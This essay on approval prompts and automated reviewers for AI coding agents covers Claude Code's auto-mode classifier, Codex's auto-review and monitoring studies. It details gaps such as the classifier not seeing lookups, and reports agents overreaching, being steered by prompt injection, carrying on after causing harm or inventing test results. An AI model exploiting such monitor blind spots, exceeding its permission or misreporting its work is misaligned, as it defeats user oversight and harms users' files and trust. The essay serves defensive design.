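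Another group first set separate rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but this group let through about 60% of the excessive actions. People had chosen "ask" in 114 of 140 cases, and they explicitly approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that ran, so most didn't run because of a careless "allow" rule.

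Yan cautions that the groups' experiences differed in several ways, so the study can't establish that fewer prompts made people less careful. Perhaps people who had written their own rules felt they had already dealt with the risk. Eighteen actions are also too few to produce much fatigue. Still, people who see fewer prompts won't necessarily read each one more carefully.

### What the case for previews still assumes

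The experiments so far have measured how people respond to accurate explanations over a short period. Concluding from them that previews would prevent accidents with shell commands requires several more assumptions.

The consequences displayed in the Ledger's user study were correct by design, so its results assume an accurate preview. Hossain and colleagues tested separately whether software could find those consequences. Of 120 actions that broke a user's restrictions, their monitor detected 107, missed seven and labelled the other six undetermined. It also raised five false alarms on 120 harmless actions. It found 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps when its records were complete, but only 51 when they were incomplete.

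Nobody has tested what reviewers do when the Ledger's statement is wrong, and its designers say this needs to be studied next. The increase in confidence found in the browser study is a reason to worry. A file list from Bash should be more reliable than a reconstruction of an agent's history, but simple previews can mislead too. For example, `try` would produce an empty list of changes for `kill $(lsof -ti :3000)`.

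The monitor also did well without any reviewer. When it blocked every action that it judged harmful or couldn't assess, successful attacks fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs against one agent, and from 58 to 7 against another. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. The drop in successful attacks was a larger improvement than any of the Ledger's displays produced in people, although the two tests used different cases. If software can already tell that an action breaks a clear restriction, there is little point in relying on a person to notice it.

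Another assumption is that people will recognise a wrong target when they see one. They probably will when the list contains `/home` and `/etc`, but they may miss a branch with an unfamiliar name, or one valuable file among 3,000 disposable ones. The wallet studies found that people recognise danger much better with an explanation in plain language, but those explanations pointed them towards the risk. It is still unknown whether a list of names alone would be enough.

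The least supported assumption is that people will keep reading previews. Participants in the Ledger study made 12 decisions in about 20 minutes, and those in the wallet studies judged six or ten requests. In Anthropic's study, testers performed worst after 50 prompts. None of the experiments that found a benefit from previews ran that long.

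## When a model does the reviewing

The reviewer in auto mode is a classifier, here a language model that allows or blocks each action, so approval prompts don't cause it fatigue. In the comparison with 1,053 testers, Anthropic found that auto mode blocked dangerous commands at the same rate however long a session had lasted. But the classifier often has only the text of the command to go on, and that text doesn't show what `BUILD_DIR` holds.

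### How auto mode reaches a decision

According to Anthropic's page on permission modes, Claude Code handles an action in auto mode in roughly this order:

1. It applies the user's and organisation's rules, as in Manual mode, but ignores rules broad enough to allow any code, such as one that allows every Python command.
2. It allows read-only actions and most edits to files in the working directory.
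3. It handles deletions of critical paths, such as the home directory, separately. `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*` counts as one because the variable might be empty. In a terminal, Ana gets a prompt with a two-minute countdown, and Claude Code refuses the command if she doesn't respond.
4. It sends everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands.

The classifier works in two stages, which Anthropic described in March 2026. In the first, it answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this stage and run immediately. If an action is flagged, the classifier reviews the same material again, this time reasoning about it before giving a final answer. The agent receives the reason for a block and can look for a safer way to continue.

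The classifier gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's own prose, the outputs of its tools and the description attached to each command, such as "Run the test suite". According to the current documentation, it also leaves out read-only lookups and adds the project's instruction file. (The documentation specifies this only for reviews that Claude Code requests itself. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now do the review.)

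Because the tool calls remain, the classifier has the text of any script the agent wrote during the session. Its instructions are to judge that text when the agent runs the script, which matters for accidents like the large losses of August and September 2026. It doesn't have the text of a Makefile that already existed, even if the agent has read it, so it may have no more information than Ana about what `make clean` will do.

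### The job abc123 problem

Suppose the agent responds to the earlier request to "cancel my job" by picking job abc123 from a list of jobs on the cluster. The classifier receives the request and the command but not the list. As Anthropic acknowledges, if the user never named abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that job in a query or invented it. It also can't check whose job it is. `kill 4121` poses the same problem, because the classifier doesn't receive the lookup that connects the number to the development server.

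Anthropic accepts this limitation mainly as a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page that the agent will read. If the classifier read the same page, the instructions could mislead it too. Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs the page. An agent that sends the passwords in `.env` to an unknown address is doing something the user didn't ask for, whatever text prompted it. Anthropic also removes the agent's prose, because the agent might wrongly assure the classifier that a target belongs to the agent.

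When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's messages and the tool outputs, the classifier caught fewer overreaching actions, perhaps because a shorter record is easier to read. It missed the fewest when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

These are good reasons to keep raw outputs away from the classifier. However, Anthropic seems to have added the messages and outputs together, so the test doesn't show that outputs alone do harm. The reasons also apply less to a short fact that the harness looks up itself, such as the owner of job abc123. The harness would still have to be careful with text that other people control, since a file name can contain instructions, as in the Copilot attack described earlier.

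### What the classifier missed in March

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, and 1,000 generated attempts to send private data elsewhere.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

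The second stage cut the number of ordinary actions blocked from about 850 to about 40, but it also let through harmful actions that the first stage had flagged. Measured in the same terms as the human reviewers, the classifier approved 99.6% of harmless actions and 17% of overreaching ones, a gap of about 83 percentage points. That is slightly wider than the largest gap in the wallet studies, but the actions were too different for the comparison to mean much. With only 52 overreaching actions tested, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the default classifier is now Sonnet 5, so current rates may differ.

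In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the dangerous action, such as a deletion or a forced push, but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, one user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the classifier took this as permission for a forced push. In other cases, it took approval of an earlier, similar action as approval of the new one. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the instructions, but every fix it tried did more harm than good.

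This limits what better information about targets could achieve. A list of the commits a forced push would erase might make the mismatch more obvious, but it wouldn't settle whether "clean up" covers erasing them. However, the 52 cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. If an agent cancelled the wrong job and nobody noticed, the case wouldn't be in the set, so the test may undercount mistakes about targets.

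### Facts that the harness looks up

By August 2026, Anthropic had started giving the classifier some facts about the state of the machine. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, such as `git reset --hard` or `rm -rf`, Claude Code runs `git status` itself and reports whether there are changed or untracked files. The classifier couldn't tell this from the command's text, and the agent can't misreport it because the report comes from the harness.

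The August announcement adds that the classifier checks whether a push or pull request goes to a public, private or trusted destination. A push that is routine in one repository can leak a company's code in another. It is unclear how thorough this check is. Anthropic's guide to configuring auto mode says the classifier treats a repository as private unless its address or something else the classifier can read indicates otherwise. If the agent looks up the repository and finds that it is public, that output doesn't reach the classifier in reviews that Claude Code requests itself, so the user has to state the fact in a message.

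By default, Claude Code's classifier blocks `rm -rf "$VAR"` if it can't find where the conversation sets the variable. It lifts the block if the user names the exact path or the agent writes the literal path into the command. This rule resembles Zed's ban on substitutions, but it covers only recursive forced deletions. It may also have a gap, because as documented it appears to accept a value set in an earlier command, and Claude Code doesn't carry variables from one command to the next.

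None of this helps with `kill $(lsof -ti :3000)`, because the classifier's input still doesn't show that Firefox is on the list. An organisation could supply such missing information itself with a Claude Code hook, which can attach a note to the result of a tool call. The classifier reads the note as information from the application. For instance, after the agent lists the jobs on a cluster, a hook could add that abc123 belongs to the user.

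The best evidence that added facts help comes from a two-week trial with Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

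The improvement on unseen attacks suggests the context helped beyond the examples Anthropic had studied. But that context included new rules for handling sensitive data as well as facts about the repository, and Anthropic didn't publish results for the facts alone. It also didn't report how many harmless actions the new version blocked, so part of the improvement could come from greater strictness. The attacks were also malicious, whereas a wrong job number is usually an honest mistake.

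### A reviewer that can look for itself

OpenAI's Codex gives its reviewer more context. *Auto-review* describes a second Codex agent that reviews requests to go beyond the sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses that commands can reach. The reviewer gets a shortened transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their outputs. If the agent found job abc123 in a list, the transcript can include that list.

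The reviewer can also run read-only checks. An early version of its instructions told it to verify the scope of a destructive command before judging it. It could run `lsof -i :3000` and find Firefox there, but OpenAI says it rarely makes such checks.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how review by a model works inside OpenAI, using 10,000 actions. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it asked the user.

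In tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial overreaching actions. Artificial cases may be easier than real ones, so this doesn't show that the reviewer is better than Claude Code's classifier, which caught 83% of real overreaching actions. Trębacz and colleagues also report that people and automated attackers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands.

An evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs is weak evidence for hiding the outputs, because few prompt injections succeeded against the Claude models even without a reviewer. The success rate was 0.09% with no reviewer, and none of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. Codex's reviewer did make a difference, since 5.83% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with it, compared with 19.03% without it or the sandbox.

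The larger gap in Codex's approach is that the reviewer never gets commands the sandbox already allows, so it can't stop a mistaken deletion inside Ana's project.

### Organising the evidence

More evidence doesn't guarantee that a model will find the important part. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which tests whether a model can find decisions by a coding agent that the user should check. One part uses 100 real sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The model gets the record up to the objection and has to identify the decision and the evidence for it.

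Sun and colleagues tested eight models on the raw record and on an organised version. A program without a language model made the organised version by grouping each request with the resulting actions and responses, separating the current task from earlier ones, and linking every item to its source. All eight models found relevant evidence more often with the organised version, and the average rose from 51% to 56% of sessions. Claude Sonnet 5, auto mode's default classifier, improved most, from 48% to 60%.

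The gains in understanding were less consistent. In another part of the benchmark, the researchers changed a program's behaviour without breaking its existing tests. With organised evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the changed code rose from 0.428 to 0.570, but its score for explaining the change stayed at 0.598. Another method of organising code, which retrieves related pieces, often did worse than the raw files, so the choice of what to include matters.

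Three models also did worse on longer sessions, finding relevant evidence in about 67% of the shortest third but only 42% of the longest third. Longer sessions may simply be harder, but the result fits Anthropic's experience that a fuller record made its classifier worse. Both findings support adding a few facts about the target rather than the whole history. AgentMonBench doesn't test this directly, because its organised version only rearranges existing evidence.

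Finding a bad decision in a record and stopping one before it takes effect are also different skills. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested both with agents doing office work for a simulated online shop. In the live test, a supervising model saw each irreversible action, such as a refund, before it ran, and could replace one action per run. The researchers measured the benefit by restoring the exact earlier state and letting the agent continue with and without the replacement.

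GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at repairing failures afterwards but the weakest of five live supervisors. On the same runs, it scored 14.5 points lower live than in hindsight. The live test was harder than approving commands in one respect, because the supervisor had to supply a better action as well as refuse a bad one. Still, a model's skill at explaining past failures is a poor reason to trust it to approve commands.

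### What remains for the person

Both products return some decisions to the user. In an interactive session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total. Codex stops the agent's turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve one retry of a refused action, but that approval covers only the exact action, and the reviewer can still refuse it.

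These escalations don't catch the classifier's misses, because an action it wrongly allows just runs. Anthropic therefore still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For example, a user can write a rule that forces a prompt before every `git push`, whatever the classifier decides. But the rule matches the text of the command, so the equivalent `git -C shop push` doesn't trigger it.

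Anthropic has some evidence from real use that handing over the other decisions does no harm. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the harm, and users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so they may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

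The user also has to supply the consent that the classifier so often misjudges. If Claude Code blocks a forced push, replying "you can force-push" doesn't clear the block. The user has to name the branch, and the approval normally covers one action. For the cluster job, the user would have to write something like "cancel job abc123". That gives the classifier the link it was missing, but the user can't responsibly write that without knowing which job abc123 is.

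## What an approval prompt should show

The user who wanted a cluster job cancelled could responsibly approve cancelling `abc123` if the prompt named the job's owner. A harness can look up the owner before anyone has to answer, just as it can look up the files and processes in the two running examples.

A good prompt would have seven fields. Some rest on evidence and others on judgement.

| Field | Where the harness gets it | Basis for including it |
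|---|---|---|
| Original command | The tool call | Judgement: an expert can check the other fields against it |
| Resolved targets | Bash, `lsof` or another read-only lookup | Indirect evidence, from office tasks and wallets |
| Effect | A dry run or trial run | Direct evidence for model reviewers, indirect for people |
| Whether the user can undo it | Git, backups or the staged copy | Accident reports, but no test of the field itself |
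| Whether it leaves the project or touches other people's property | Real paths and recorded owners | Accident reports, but no test of the field itself |
| What the harness couldn't determine | The harness's own failed lookups | Judgement |
| Source of each fact | The harness | Judgement |

In the accident reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 42% of the cases with actual harm or a working attack involved harm beyond the project, to system files, personal files or secrets.

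The evidence about effects is stronger. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, which runs each command in a container without network access, records what it does and gives a second model a short report. If that model allows the command, Caper keeps the results. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason. The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a routine tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file, and on 102 harmless versions with the same request and command.

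| What the reviewing model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Also a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Also the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The observed effects, without the changes inside files | 13.7% | 2.9% |

Predicted effects prevented harm at least as well as observed ones, but with predictions alone the reviewer still blocked most of the harmless tools. It could clear them only when it had a record of what they did. The researchers ran each task once, and none of the tools tried to detect the trial. People may also use such a record differently than this reviewer did, though they face the same difficulty when two commands look identical.

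### Why the facts should come from the machine

The agent is a poor source for these facts. Zhong and colleagues found that in 68% of the public complaints that describe the agent's reaction to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In another 11%, it made false claims, such as invented test results. These figures don't measure how often agents do this in ordinary use.

In explaining why Codex has a separate reviewer, OpenAI says that optimising the main agent to complete the task creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. The same pressure could affect the agent's description of a command in the approval prompt. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page can also influence that description, but can't easily change the owner that the operating system records for a process.

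Names reported by the machine can mislead too, because a program can choose its own process name and whoever creates a file chooses the file's name. The prompt should display names as plain data, next to facts that are harder to fake, such as the owner and the real path. It can keep the agent's description if the description is labeled as the agent's.

If the user has set a limit, the prompt should also quote it. When Hossain and colleagues stopped their monitor from comparing actions with the user's restrictions, it caught 30 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69, and its false alarms on 120 harmless actions rose from 5 to 15. A general warning that a command deletes files is therefore a poor substitute for quoting the user's own instruction, such as "keep my notes".

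### Prompts for the two running examples

A typical prompt for the clean-up command contains little more than this:

```
Bash command
Clear old build output
rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*
Approve?   [Yes]  [No]
```

With the seven fields, it could look like this:

```
Delete 2 files from /home/ana/shop/build?

Command         rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*
Targets         app.js, index.html              (Bash)
Effect          Deletes both files, 340 KB      (file system)
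Undo            No. Git has no copy of either   (Git)
Location        Inside the project; Ana's files (file system)
Not determined  Nothing
Agent's reason  "Clear old build output"

[Delete these 2 files]  [Refuse]
```

Ana knows her next build will recreate both files, so she can approve this even though Git can't restore them. The heading contains the facts she needs most, in case she reads nothing else.

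If `BUILD_DIR` is empty, the harness should block the command without asking her, and tell the agent that the variable is empty. No ordinary task requires deleting `/home`, and software can recognise the danger by itself. Hossain and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which software decides the clear cases and refers uncertain ones to people, spelling out what evidence is missing.

The current prompt for the port would be just as short:

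```
Bash command
Free port 3000
kill $(lsof -ti :3000)
Approve?   [Yes]  [No]
```

A better one would name both programs:

```
Stop 2 programs, including Firefox?

Command         kill $(lsof -ti :3000)
Targets         node server.js (4121), listening on port 3000
                firefox (95655), connected to port 3000   (lsof, ps)
Effect          Tells both programs to quit
Undo            You can restart them, but not recover unsaved work
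Location        Both belong to Ana; the agent started only node

(system, harness log)
Not determined  Whether Firefox has unsaved work
Agent's reason  "Free port 3000"

[Stop only node]  [Stop both]  [Refuse]
```

The first button matters as much as the list, because Ana probably wants to free the port and keep Firefox open. Without that button, she would have to refuse the command and explain. Microsoft's *Use tools with agents*, a guide for the VS Code editor, describes doing this in Copilot sessions, where the user can't edit a terminal command in the prompt. Whichever button she presses, the harness has to act on the programs she saw, even if different programs are using the port by then.

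### Summarising 48,000 deletions

For the mirror accident of September 2026, a list of every file would be useless. The prompt before the script ran, if there was one, might have looked like this:

```
PowerShell command
Refresh the project mirror
.\refresh-mirror.ps1
Approve?   [Yes]  [No]
```

In the version below, the counts come from the developer's account. The names, sizes and times are invented.

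```
Delete 55,550 files? 48,218 are OUTSIDE the mirror.

Command         .\refresh-mirror.ps1
Outside         D:\shop         48,218 files, through 614 junctions
                Includes the project's Git history
                Newest: src\checkout.ts, edited 4 minutes ago
                Largest: data\catalogue.db, 2.1 GB
Expected        D:\shop-mirror   7,332 files
Undo            No. The remote copy is out of date   (Git)
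Not determined  Nothing
Source          Trial run on a staged copy
Agent's reason  "Refresh the project mirror"

[Refuse]  [Show all 55,550 files]
```

This prompt has no approve button, because the user asked for a new mirror and the script would destroy the original. The summary follows a few fixed rules:

- Count files by their real location, after following links.
- Put anything outside the expected folder first, even if it is a single file.
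- Name the newest and largest items, and any that have no other copy.
- State how many items the summary leaves out, and offer the full list.

The expected folder should come from the user's request or an earlier approval. If the agent could choose it, a mistaken agent could widen it to include the live project.

Caper shortens its reports in a similar way. The target length is about 4 kilobytes, with a maximum of 8. If a report is too long, Caper takes the files that a command read and groups them by folder, then replaces them with counts. It summarises the changes last. It always keeps the number of events left out and any uncertainties. In one set of tests, the median report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the raw record.

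Counts alone may still not show the damage. In one of Wu, Chen and colleagues' examples, a database migration also dropped three tables. A list of changed files would contain only `app.db`, but Caper reported that the file had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the reviewer blocked the command. My rules could also miss a small, old photograph in the expected folder, because it is neither the newest nor the largest item and the harness may not know whether a copy exists elsewhere.

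The trial run is also the hardest part to build. The tools `try` and YoloFS run on Linux, so a Windows harness would need another way to stage changes. Even without a trial run, the prompt could have warned that the folder contained 614 links into the live project and that the script might follow them.

### What to do when a target can't be resolved

A warning like that is honest, but it leaves the user with a difficult decision. The harness can often make it easier by trying these steps in order:

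1. If a read-only lookup can find the target, have the agent restate the command with literal names.
2. If the command affects only local files, run it on a staged copy with the network off, and review the result. This suits `make clean` and `rm $(./list-old-files.sh)`.
3. If it does more than that, ask for a narrower command. In place of `curl <url> | sh`, the agent can download the script, let someone read it and then run the saved copy.
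4. If part of the effect is still unknown, set a limit that makes the worst case acceptable. The operating system can restrict writes to `/home/ana/shop/build`, or a tool may accept a maximum number of deletions.
5. If no limit does that, refuse and give the reason.

With a limit, Ana doesn't need to know every target. She only has to decide whether she could accept losing everything within it. The limit has to restrict what the program does when it runs, not just the command's text.

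Refusing every uncertain action would keep agents from finishing some harmless tasks. When Hossain and colleagues gave their monitor incomplete records and had it block whatever it couldn't assess, the agent finished 76.7% of its harmless tasks, compared with 83.3% when the records were complete.

A refusal is less disruptive if the agent learns the reason. With Caper, agents safely completed 60.8% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 17.6% when nobody reviewed the commands. In one task, a deployment tool would also have overwritten a source file. After Caper blocked the tool, the agent copied the files to the staging folder itself.

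### What current products document

Anthropic, Zed, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describe when each product asks for approval and what it checks. None appears to document a prompt that shows which files a shell command would delete or whether the user could recover them.

| Product | When it asks about shell commands | What it does about targets |
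|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual mode | Before most commands that aren't read-only, and before `find -delete` even if a rule allows `find *` | Checks where links lead for its file tools, and refuses if it can't tell |
| Codex, default settings | When a command needs the network or has to write outside the workspace | Limits writes to the workspace and temporary folders, and keeps `.git` read-only |
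| VS Code, Manual permissions | Before risky commands such as `rm`, and before writes it detects outside the workspace | Can limit an approval to a command, file or folder |
| Zed | Before commands that no rule allows or blocks | Rejects most commands that contain variables or inner commands |

Claude Code comes closest to showing a resolved target. In auto mode, if a write inside the working folders would follow a link outside them, the user normally gets a prompt that names the real destination. Extending this to deletions would cover much of the mirror accident. Claude Code also offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the saved rule would allow, though it shows the rule as a text pattern rather than a list of effects.

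Codex relies more on limits than on prompts. If `BUILD_DIR` were empty, the command would become `rm -rf /*`. Codex's sandbox would protect Ana's documents, but the command would still delete files in her project, because the project is inside `/home` and Codex can write to it. She could restore committed files from the protected `.git` folder, but not her uncommitted work.

Microsoft describes automatic approval of terminal commands as "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", because VS Code can miss file writes or misread a command. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* adds that requiring approval for edits to sensitive files doesn't guarantee that a command won't change them.

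### Labels in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, lets a tool's author label what the tool does. According to a post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, there are four yes-or-no labels for behaviour:

| Label | What it declares | If the author leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | No |
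| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | No |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside systems | Yes |

The defaults are sensibly cautious, but a label is only the tool author's claim. A dishonest author can label a tool read-only and have it delete files, so the standard requires harnesses to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted source. Even an honest label describes the tool rather than the particular call, so it can't show what that call will do. `delete_file` is destructive whether it deletes a cache or a thesis, and a general shell tool has to count as destructive even when it only runs `ls`.

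Labels are still useful for deciding when to ask. Codex always requires approval for a tool labeled destructive, even if it is also labeled read-only. This is a good rule, since an author gains little by falsely labeling a tool destructive. The post describes a harness that lists the files before `delete_file` runs, but the harness has to get that list from the call and the file system, not the labels. As of March 2026, no harness displayed the labels in its approval prompts. A working group is considering whether a tool should evaluate some labels at each call, which would bring them closer to previews.

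### When fewer prompts do more

Longer prompts take more effort to read, and people already approve nearly everything. Even a clear prompt interrupts them, and reviewers in the Ledger study took about twice as long when they had more facts. On this view, effort would be better spent on sandboxes and undo than on prompts, because they work even when nobody is paying attention.

Many developers seem to want such protections. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy. Of 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned reliability, 35% being able to see what the agent does, 34% limits on the agent, and 19% ways to reverse or contain its mistakes. One respondent wanted to set exact limits "without having to supervise every action". The researchers recommend previews and rollback, but say the benefit of previews still needs to be tested.

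The alternatives can also fail. A sandbox that was too strict or too loose contributed to 41 of the 290 accident reports. Some sandboxes blocked test suites and builds, and users turned them off after repeated requests to run commands outside them. Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 papers and systems in *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found that the only alternative to constant requests that commercial agents tend to offer is review by a model that users can't always control.

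Undo works only if someone notices the damage. On Caper's 102 dangerous tasks, agents using YoloFS could inspect and reverse their own changes, but 35.3% of the tasks still ended in harm. The test measured only the agents' behavior, so it doesn't show how much of that harm a person would have caught in a final review.

Fewer prompts are better for most work inside a project. If a staged copy or a recent commit can restore the files, asking before every edit or build wastes attention the user will need later. A final review of the changes is enough, provided the copy includes files Git ignores, such as `.env`.

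A detailed prompt is worth the interruption when an action can't be undone or affects someone else's property. That includes making payments, sending messages, reading secrets, deleting a colleague's branch and changing a live database. It also includes deleting the only copy of a personal file, unless the harness can stage the deletion.

The port example needs a mixture of the two. The harness can stop a development server without asking Ana if the agent started it, and show her the list only if it includes a program the agent didn't start.
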